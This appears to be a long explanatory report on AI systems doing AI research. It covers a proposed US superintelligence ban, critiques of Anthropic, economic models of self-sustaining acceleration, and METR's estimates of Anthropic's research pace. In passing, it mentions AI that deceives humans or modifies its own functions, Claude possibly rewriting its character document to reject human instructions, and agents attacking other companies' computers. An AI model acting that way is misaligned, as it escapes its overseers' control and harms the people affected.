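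The November statement against Anthropic mainly condemns the company. Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. The sentence that the Future of Life Institute quotes from the statement calls on people to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance", but does not identify any research to prohibit. In a separate comment, Aguirre, who also signed, demanded that Anthropic immediately stop its drive for recursive self-improvement, then push for laws that force its competitors to do the same.

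The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. It has three parts that bear on automated research:

- **A permanent ban on superintelligence.** Nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.
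- **A temporary pause on advanced AI.** The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.
- **A ban on dangerous precursors.** Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or for a system to modify its own functions.

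The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The introduced bill covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to the release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A model that equalled professionals at many kinds of office work might have met the early definition but would not meet the later one.

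The pause would cover frontier models but not most experiments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or just over 10²⁵ operations. A small experiment with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens would need about 1/85,000 as many.

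After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which also campaigns on the danger of superintelligence, declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

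Other opponents have sued to halt development by five companies. A court order would normally bind only the companies named in the suit, so other developers could continue.

### Three hard cases

A law that bans AI from improving AI must define that activity, and AI companies still disagree on whether it includes any work done with AI's help or only work AI does fully autonomously. Three ordinary jobs show how much depends on the definition.

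**A model writes training code and an engineer reviews it.** Under the broad definition, a ban would cover this and halt much of the everyday work at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. Casar described the target more narrowly, as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Under that description, this job would probably be lawful because the engineer is still developing the AI. But if the engineer approved the code without reading it, the company would comply with the rule while losing the understanding the rule was meant to protect.

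An agent tuning an experiment changes a setting such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step alters the network, then reruns the experiment and keeps the better result. Simple search programs have done this for years, so a ban on all automatic tuning would outlaw tools that nobody considers dangerous. Yet thousands of agents tuning experiments continuously could do a large part of a company's research. A rule that lists forbidden tasks cannot easily account for this difference in scale.

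A model proposes a new architecture (a design for the neural network), and a person decides to test it. This comes closest to designing a successor, although the model may have written only a paragraph. Credit for the result can be hard to divide, as OpenAI's researchers found when they worked with Codex, and it is unclear whether the words "instead of humans" cover such cases. A researcher at home could also ask a public chatbot for the paragraph.

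The bill's precursor ban concerns what a system is able to do, so it avoids sorting jobs into kinds, but both a strict and a lenient reading cause problems. A model that writes good training code could probably rewrite parts of its own software if someone gave it access, so a strict reading would outlaw today's coding agents. A lenient reading might cover only systems that actually alter themselves. Claude could then lead much of the work on its successor without breaking the rule, because building another model doesn't change Claude's own functions.

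The pause on large training runs does more to stop recursive self-improvement than either reading does. During the pause, agents could still design and run small experiments, but nobody could use the results to train a more capable frontier model, so no successor could take over the research. But the results would accumulate, and developers could use them all at once when the pause ended.

Alternatively, a rule could set a cutoff date and allow capability research only with models that existed by then. Nobody would have to decide whether writing code or proposing an architecture counted as self-improvement, and the tools researchers already use would remain lawful. The rule would still have to separate capability research from safety research, as waiting periods would.

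### Verification, China and safety research

Raus (2026) objects in an opinion column, *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, that no technical, scientific or legal definition can determine when a model has become superintelligent. The bill, introduced after he wrote, contains a definition, but someone would still have to choose tests for "most domains" of human cognition. Legislators often leave such details to an agency, and this bill could leave them to its new department. The difficulty is more serious here because a developer who guessed wrong could go to prison.

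A broad ban is easier to verify than a narrow one. If 10,000 chips each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would need about 29 days to reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors could look for a cluster of that size and the electricity it uses. Use of a finished model is much harder to classify. The chips do similar work whether an agent is writing code for a shopping website or for the next Claude, so an inspector would need access to the company's records. A ban limited to automated research would therefore be harder to enforce, though it would preserve more of AI's benefits.

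Raus also argues that China would ignore a ban and that the United States would be restricting only itself. The bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would take effect whether or not either was in place. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to this.

Supporters can reply that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control. That is persuasive to people who think loss of control is likely, but others will still see a ban by America alone as helping China. The politics are also unfavourable. Trump told the UN in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, though days earlier senior American and Chinese officials had pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call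 for control*.

A ban would also deprive safety researchers of some of their tools. They fine-tune models to test ways of making them safer, and companies use the same technique to correct faults in models already on sale. Unless the bill exempts such work, the pause would stop both uses of fine-tuning on the largest models. A company that found a dangerous fault could still add a separate filter or withdraw the model, but could not retrain it. A ban on automated research would also rule out work like Anthropic's April experiment on weak models supervising stronger ones.

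The loss would matter less if the ban worked. Safety researchers are in a hurry because new models keep arriving, and a halt would give them more time. They could still study the behaviour and inner workings of existing models. But if the only convincing evidence of safety came from more capable systems, the ban would keep researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. Brakel's condition, that the research to make self-improvement safe must come first, assumes that researchers can do enough of it without those systems.

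Raus would rather enforce existing laws against hacking, fraud and theft, and amend them where necessary. Those laws mostly punish harm after it happens, which works when a court can compensate the victims and deter the next offender. This approach does not address the concern of critics whose main fear is an irreversible mistake.

### The charges against Anthropic

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic's executives of publicly warning that self-improving AI could cause human extinction while privately driving the race towards it and presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. The institute's examples include an investor presentation, leaked in 2023, in which Anthropic promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching".

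Most of the institute's other evidence is public, and much of it comes from Anthropic. The company published figures on how much of its research Claude does, and disclosed in its share prospectus that it might soon reach its threshold for automated research. These disclosures weaken the charge of secrecy but not the charge of inconsistency, since Anthropic continues to do what it warns about. Amodei defends this with his general case for continuing, and the company can also point to its delayed training run and its 14-day waiting period.

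The institute overstates two of its more specific charges. It cites METR to claim that Anthropic's pursuit of self-improvement has made AI development nearly twice as fast, but METR's estimate covered only progress at Anthropic. It also says that Anthropic removed "key tripwires" for recursive self-improvement. Anthropic did drop its pledge to pause, but it still has a threshold for automated research. It declared that threshold met eight days before the institute published the charge.

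The charge about lobbying is harder to answer. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden certain state laws on AI and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock says Anthropic now calls the draft a mistake, but he does not find that plausible.

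Amodei takes a very different position in his November essay. He would let the government block unsafe models and leave states largely free to adopt stronger protections, and he promises to make passing such laws one of his top priorities. To test this promise, Bullock proposes that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

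## The case that the danger is overstated

Anthropic also has critics who think it worries too much. Some doubt that humans will lose control of AI research done by AI. Others argue that restraining the research would do more harm than the research itself. The first argument rests mostly on economics and the second mostly on politics, so either could be right without the other.

### How the feedback loop works

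*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when AI progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same.

Their model has two main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, rises when researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. AI capability, *C*, depends on *A* and on the computing power used in training. More capable models help find further improvements, which raises *A* again. This loop weakens because researchers find the easiest ideas first, so later ones take more effort. Many ideas also need large experiments, so a shortage of chips can hold up even a huge staff of AI researchers.

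The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% rise in another. If *Ȧ* is the rate at which efficiency improves, the acceleration sustains itself when

ε_{Ȧ,A} + ε_{Ȧ,C} · ε_{C,A} > 1

The first term measures how past improvements affect the search for new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, so steady progress takes more and more research. The second term, the feedback loop through AI, is the effect of efficiency on capability multiplied by the effect of capability on the rate of improvement. If the two terms sum to 1, doubling efficiency doubles the rate of improvement, and efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. The sum has to exceed 1 for that percentage rate to rise.

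Two invented cases, one on each side of the threshold, show the difference. Both hold staff and computing power fixed.

| | Weak loop | Strong loop |
|---|---|---|
| ε_{Ȧ,A} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ε_{Ȧ,C} · ε_{C,A} | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| First doubling of efficiency | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 11.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 42 months | 6.4 months |

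With the weak loop, progress continues but slows down. With the strong loop, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, and the times between doublings add up to about 15 years, after which efficiency would in theory be infinite. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. A loop only slightly above the threshold would therefore meet this definition, even though progress would be slow at first.

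### How strong the loop is now

To estimate the loop's real strength, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity, research effort (*R*), and rearrange the condition:

[ε_{Ȧ,R} / (1 − ε_{Ȧ,A})] · ε_{R,C} · ε_{C,A} > 1

The part in brackets is the return to research. They set it at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. For the last factor they use 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. The middle factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index (the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8) would have to make research about 15% more productive.

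The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, and 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 is about 0.59, well below the threshold of 1. A gain of 20% a point would give 1.3, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

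The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Engineers probably overstate how much AI helps them, and their work is only part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies that its researchers are more than twice as productive. A twofold gain would put the loop at only 0.28.

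However, 9% is an average over more than a year of progress, and the gain from each point has probably been rising. A steady rise from 3% to 15% would also average 9%, but the loop would now be at the threshold.

Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the economists who built the model, call their numbers "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports that experts disagree wildly about how much a million excellent AI researchers would speed up progress. To get better evidence, a developer could randomly give its teams different amounts of staff and computing power and compare the results, but this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

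### What could hold the loop back

Experiments are one possible bottleneck. They took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, with final training runs taking the rest. If automated researchers cannot replace experiments with better thinking, adding more of them will only lengthen the wait for chips.

Some new methods also help only in very large models. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues suggest the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is the computing power used for training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips.

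AI may also help with only part of the work. It tends to do best where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and worse where checking is slow and expensive, such as designing a new architecture. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that cost the same. If AI made one of them free, efficiency would double, but gains would then stop until AI could improve the other. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with a harvest, and notes that many observers think the agents have picked only the low-hanging fruit so far.

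These limits could produce a burst of progress that fades, but developers can loosen some of them. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* points out that if better software is not enough to cause runaway progress, AI that also improves chip designs and chip factories still might. This would take longer because factories take time to build. Politics could slow it further. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

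The acceleration might also be confined to mathematics, coding and other work that is easy to check. That would limit its effect on the wider economy, but it would not make the acceleration safe, because whether a hack has worked is also easy to check. OpenAI has already found a model to be at its Critical level in cybersecurity.

### What the developers' figures show

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, is more doubtful than Cunningham and colleagues. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, compared with only about 1.7 times by Cunningham's numbers. The gap between these two sceptical estimates shows how uncertain the strength of the loop is.

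Naam's best evidence is OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. He estimates that over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, with no clear improvement by July. Benchmarks suggested that a model of that period could achieve the same success rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. Fully automated research would require AI to complete many connected tasks, some of them lasting weeks, and Anthropic reported no work that Claude did fully autonomously.

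METR found a similar gap in March when it looked at AI agents' solutions to a well-known coding benchmark. About half of those that passed the benchmark's tests were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

Naam's figures are weaker evidence about speed. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher days if its failures are quick to spot, so 80% reliability is a strict standard for usefulness. His article also came out in September, before OpenAI reported its agents' improvement up to October and before METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing so too.

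Naam's October paper, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, addresses the argument that developers could overcome diminishing returns by running enormous numbers of agents at once. It finds that extra agents help to solve many problems faster but add much less to the ability to solve harder ones. This is a good reason to doubt that large numbers of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs. It is less reassuring about safety, since faster research leaves people less time to check the work.

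Other sceptics rely more on experience than on measurements. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre replied in the same article that companies are now much closer to such leaps. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote in June that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement, according to Scientific American. Also in Scientific American, Noah Giansiracusa said he expected AI to keep progressing, perhaps faster, and saw no cause for concern. He also doubted that Anthropic's call for a slowdown was genuine. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, which is some evidence that the call was sincere but not evidence of how fast AI will improve.

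### Fast progress without a runaway

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. If the loop has strength *x* (the full product in the rearranged condition) and staff and computing power keep growing as before, each 1% gain leads to a further gain of *x*%, then another of *x*²%, and so on. The pace of progress settles at 1/(1 − *x*) times what it would have been without the feedback.

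Cunningham's figures imply a loop strength of 0.59, which would eventually make progress about 2.4 times as fast. A strength of 0.28 would make it 1.4 times as fast. If Naam measures the loop in the same way, his estimate implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 and a speedup of 11% to 25%. Anthropic's threshold describes a doubling of the pace, which could happen at a strength of 0.5, only half of what a runaway requires. These figures are a rough guide, because the formula assumes that the strength stays constant and that the effects have had time to build up.

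Safety work would have to speed up by the same amount just to keep its present position. Cunningham and colleagues themselves warn that rapid gains in capability would leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place.

The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that the debate about an intelligence explosion matters much. His Noahpinion article *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each step of AI progress has cost more than the last. He contrasts this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI research resembles mathematics, because AI can practise it thousands of times and check the answers. Smith thinks the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. But he also points out that nobody calls it an explosion that AI went, in about three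 years, from struggling with arithmetic to solving problems no mathematician had been able to solve.

Smith adds that slowing down would do little good if an intelligence explosion were possible. Halving the pace might postpone it from 2032 to 2037, but alignment research would still fall behind as soon as the explosion began. If progress is steady, slowing down could work, because researchers could use the extra time. The prediction that progress will be steady is therefore a poor argument against slowing down.

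### Who gains from regulation?

In May 2025 David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, called loss of control and widespread unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said companies were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry or its largest companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his statements from May 2025 onward.

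One of Sacks's own fears about automated research is that Claude could revise the document that defines its character and come to see itself as a being free to reject human instructions. He therefore disagrees with Anthropic both about which dangers are real and about who should deal with them.

The French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments about regulation, according to Daily Sabah, which does not quote him. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes how the strategy would raise rivals' costs. Anthropic admits outside evaluators voluntarily, then asks governments to make its competitors do the same. A burden that Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage once the law imposes it on everyone else. Il Foglio compares this to the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which preachers support a ban on moral grounds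 and smugglers support it for profit, and says that Anthropic plays both roles.

The strength of this charge depends on the rule. Large companies can more easily afford tests, audits and lawyers, as Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would equal 0.1% of revenue for a company that earned $20 billion and 20% for one that earned $100 million. Amodei's proposals cover only frontier developers, which already spend far more than that on chips, but the proposals could still discourage a smaller company from trying to reach the frontier.

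A waiting period mainly causes delay, and the leader may have the most to lose from it. Freedom Bunker quotes a critic who accuses Anthropic of wanting a speed limit so that its competitors have to wait while it catches up. If the critic is right, the rule would narrow the gap between companies rather than protect the leader.

The argument from motive doesn't show whether a rule is good. A company that makes seat belts would profit from a law requiring them, and the belts would still save lives. Anthropic's interests are a reason to seek independent evidence and to check for provisions that help Anthropic more than they help the public. Il Foglio does some of this with a criticism that would be just as valid if Amodei had nothing to gain. It objects that he predicted a swarm of agents could control much of the internet within 6 to 12 months but did not explain how he reached that figure.

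Motives are also hard to establish. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports Amodei's list of decisions that put the company at some disadvantage, including delaying the release of a powerful model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

Past false alarms are better evidence that the danger is overstated than the motives of the people warning about it. Blaze Media recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company held back its full GPT-2 model for fear that it would be used for fake news and spam, and that the model now looks primitive. This is a fair reason to discount predictions by the same people. But some AI agents have already attacked other companies' computers, so the GPT-2 episode gives little reason to doubt that particular danger.

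Exaggerating the danger could also distract from other problems. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told Daily Sabah that the real danger is already here, in lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power. She objects to the companies' priorities, and her argument does not support Sacks's wish for lighter regulation.

### Who would check the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's November essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei writes at length about how to align AI but never about how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the existing companies to write the rules and keep new competitors out. Sacks worries about delay. In August he called a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for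 licences, and predicted that models would have to queue for approval.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that the evaluators would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Hot Air is a partisan blog, but conflicts of interest are a real risk in a small field where many experts know one another. A law could reduce the risk by having an agency choose the evaluators and by excluding anyone with a stake in any developer.

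Anthropic's draft bill from the autumn included a check on the regulator. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court and support the request with an independent evaluator's assessment. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces his statement. In his November essay, Amodei wrote only that a decision to block would follow "a defined administrative process", which could give an agency more power than the draft bill would.

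Stronger checks also make it harder to act quickly. Critics such as Charlie Bullock already thought the draft made it too difficult to stop a dangerous model, while Le Pogam fears that stopping one would be too easy. Even without a new law, the Trump administration has restricted frontier models with few rules to guide it, so a law that required evidence and allowed appeals could leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now.

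### Would China win?

Sacks predicted in August that "China's gonna win" if the United States adopted the testing body. Freedom Bunker points out that Amodei's proposed law would bind only American companies. It also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 4 November, is only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index of AI models.

The danger depends on how long the restraint lasts. Sacks compares the testing body to American regulators of drugs and aircraft, which he says take years to approve new products. A delay of years would use up any lead the United States has. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would probably cause a delay shorter than ChinaTalk's estimate of that lead, but it could still be too long if the two countries are almost level, as the index suggests.

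The argument about China also fits poorly with the argument that AI research will not enter a self-sustaining acceleration. A few months' lead matters most if AI can quickly turn it into a much larger one. Cunningham and colleagues expect this under such an acceleration, when small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in power. If diminishing returns hold, the country in second place may stay a few months behind. A short lead could still be dangerous in a field such as hacking, where an attacker can do lasting damage in that time. But anyone who believes that a 60-day wait would decide the contest must also believe that AI progress could soon become very fast, which is what Anthropic is worried about.

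## Whether a developer can tell in time that research is accelerating

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised stronger safeguards once automated research passes certain thresholds, so a company that is slow to notice it has passed one will strengthen its safeguards late. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the best-documented case so far. In February it judged that AI progress was roughly steady. On 10 November it declared that it had met its threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

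### The February report and METR's objections

In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to do all the work of its researchers.

Anthropic's tests were already becoming less useful. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most of an internal set of tasks that included improving machine-learning code, so those tasks could not measure how much better a later model was. It scored 0.613 on another set, which imitated the work of Anthropic's own researchers. A score below 0.6, a threshold the test designer had chosen by judgment, would have let the company rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher.

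Anthropic also asked 16 technical staff whether three months of work on the surrounding software would probably let the model replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them thought so. Staff found that the model could not manage a loosely defined task lasting a week, and that it knew too little about the company to set priorities. Their estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling.

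To estimate the pace of progress directly, Anthropic asked how much extra computing power its previous model would have needed to match the new one. If each new model is worth a fourfold increase in computing power, and the time between models falls from six months to three, the pace has doubled. Anthropic's best estimate was that progress had been "relatively steady" over the past year, but it had low confidence in this.

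In May, METR published a review of this part of the report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It thought the survey had too few participants and answer options that were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Even a unanimous no from a group this small would be weak evidence, because if 18% of all staff believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of 15 would still include none of them about one time in 20.

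METR also objected that Anthropic had looked only for full automation, although research could speed up a great deal before then. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, measures that change before finished models do.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. By May it could draw on its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. This evidence was reassuring, but it came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

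METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was also out of date, since it covers Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had in April. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* describes how far Mythos jumped ahead of the earlier trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It conceded that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly" because the details were sensitive, so outsiders could not check what caused the jump. The post suggests that Anthropic's use of more computing power also contributed.

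### Why twice the productivity is not twice the pace

In the February report, the typical employee surveyed said their productivity had doubled, while Anthropic saw no clear change in the pace of progress. Both could be right, because progress depends on more than researchers' work, and a shortage of chips for experiments can slow that work.

To illustrate the size of the difference with invented values, suppose AI multiplies researchers' productivity by *p*, but a shortage of chips means their methods improve only *p*^0.5 times as fast. If half of progress normally comes from better methods and half from growth in computing power, overall progress is ½*p*^0.5 + ½ times as fast as before.

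| Researchers' productivity | Improvement in methods | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times as fast | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times as fast | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times |

In this example, doubling productivity raises the pace by only about 21%, an increase Anthropic could easily have missed in February. Productivity has to rise ninefold to double the pace.

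The result depends heavily on how much the supply of chips limits research. If the exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.5, a twelvefold gain in productivity would make progress about 1.6 times as fast, compared with about 3.3 times as fast if it were 0.7. A company that knew exactly how productive its researchers were could therefore still be unsure whether it had crossed Anthropic's threshold.

### What surveys, code and benchmarks miss

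Staff surveys are quick and can pick up a change before a new model is finished, but the answers are hard to believe. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as normal. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into their answers.

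People can also believe that AI is speeding up their work when it is slowing them down. METR demonstrated this in a 2025 experiment, summarized in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards they believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had raised it by 19%. The programmers used tools from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about whether today's agents help.

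A developer can measure code output without relying on anyone's impressions. The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge, for example, rose eightfold. But when code takes less effort to write, engineers also write code that would not have been worth their time before, so the value of their work rises by less than its quantity. Amy Deng of METR instead used 5,305 records of METR staff working with Claude Code to put an upper limit on the time the tool saved. Such records capture more of the work than a count of lines does, but they still don't show whether the work led to a better model.

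Benchmarks measure the models themselves. An index that combines many tests stays useful longer than any single test, because evaluators can add harder ones. Its main weakness is that it favours work that is easy to grade. METR cautioned that acceleration might be limited to "well-specified tasks" and might not extend to "messy" ones, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, an Associated Press report. Benchmark scores also come late, since a developer must train a model before testing it.

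All these methods need a baseline without AI help, and no frontier developer works without it any more. An earlier period can serve as the baseline and provides real data, but that period may have been unusually slow. If a company's models now gain 19 points a year on some index, progress is 1.9 times as fast as an earlier rate of 10 points a year, but less than 1.5 times as fast as a rate of 13. The alternative is to estimate how fast the company would be moving today without AI, which nobody can observe.

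Outsiders can study public contests and records instead of relying on company data. METR has classified the human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It has also looked for acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Anyone can check this evidence, but it may reveal little about a company that has better models and far more chips than the contestants.

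### "Less than a factor of 2"

In its August risk report, Anthropic no longer described progress as steady and wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", Zinner reports. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had started the speedup in 2025, but thought its models had since become a key factor in keeping progress fast. The company concluded that it had not met its threshold, though it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

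Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be stronger than its best Mythos model, and did not plan to release it. Anyone who measured progress only by public models would therefore have missed the newest evidence.

"Less than a factor of 2" could describe a speedup of 10% or 90%. After comparing the public report with the private version and other internal data, METR reported on 5 November that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR calculated that figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was therefore accurate, but it did not show how close the company was to its threshold.

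METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the last day the report covered, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. A more precise measurement would not have settled the disagreement, because the policy's other conditions require judgment about AI's role in the doubling and where the trend is heading.

METR's correction came 113 days after 15 July. If progress was twice as fast as before, Anthropic made more than seven months of progress at the old pace in that time. It also completed at least two more internal models, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. When the report came out, Anthropic's outside trustees had not used their power to request an external review, as Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

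### METR's estimate for October

METR's broader assessment, published the same day, is the strongest public evidence that Anthropic's research has sped up. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, using data on unreleased models, past gains in efficiency, computing power and staffing, as well as about 15 interviews. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

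Anthropic had given lower figures in its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models. Zvi quotes estimates of at least 1.5 from the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes newer, unreleased models.

| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
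| Anthropic's February report | "Relatively steady", with low confidence |
| Anthropic's August report, public version | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 times |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR's November assessment | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different models and dates and may use different methods, so the drop from 1.97 to 1.7 is not evidence that research slowed down. The threshold of 2 lies well inside METR's interval in the last row, so the benchmark scores can't show whether a company has doubled its pace.

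METR itself judged, partly from evidence that Anthropic redacted, that the pace had roughly doubled from its level between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The estimate might be too high if Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow or if the index puts too much weight on tasks that are easy to check. It might be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index has sometimes understated gains in real use. METR also reported disagreement within its team.

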